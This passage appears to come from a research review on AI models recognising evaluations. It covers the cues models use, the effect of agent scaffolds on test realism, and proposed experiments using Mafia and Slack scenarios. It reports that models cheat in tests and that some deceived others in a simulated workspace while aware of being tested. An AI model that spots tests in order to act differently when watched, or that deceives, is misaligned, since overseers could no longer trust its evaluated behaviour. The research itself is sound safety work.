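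Larger models may rely less on layout. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain how they recognised tests. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with under five billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by the largest two. All six are much smaller than current leading models.

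The software around a model can also make a test more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran coding tests inside real agent programs such as Claude Code. They then asked the tested model whether the test transcript or one from a real session looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 9% of the time without the real program and 21% with it. For four other models, the figure never rose above 3%. The change affected the instructions and tool descriptions, so it can't show what turns contribute.

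Making a test more realistic doesn't always change how models behave. When researchers at Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code, the share of tests that looked more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated didn't change significantly.

None of these studies isolates turn structure. The closest evidence is informal and comes from *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), which put a series of ethical scenarios to AI characters in one continuous conversation. A sceptical character called it a "lightning round". Each character answered each question only once, and the study did not repeat the questions in separate conversations for comparison.

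Models can recognize tests that imitate real work, too. Some of the models in Taraz and colleagues' simulated Slack workspace showed substantial awareness of being tested but still deceived others.

The proposed Mafia game is poorly suited to studying recognition because it is obviously a game in every format. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the environment, and in Mafia the task alone is enough to cause it. The Slack staffing task would be more suitable. Researchers could run it in all four formats and afterwards ask a copy of each agent whether the situation was real. A simulated clock might itself look artificial, so they should also run some of the asynchronous conversations in real time to avoid mistaking the clock's effect for an effect of asynchronous conversation.
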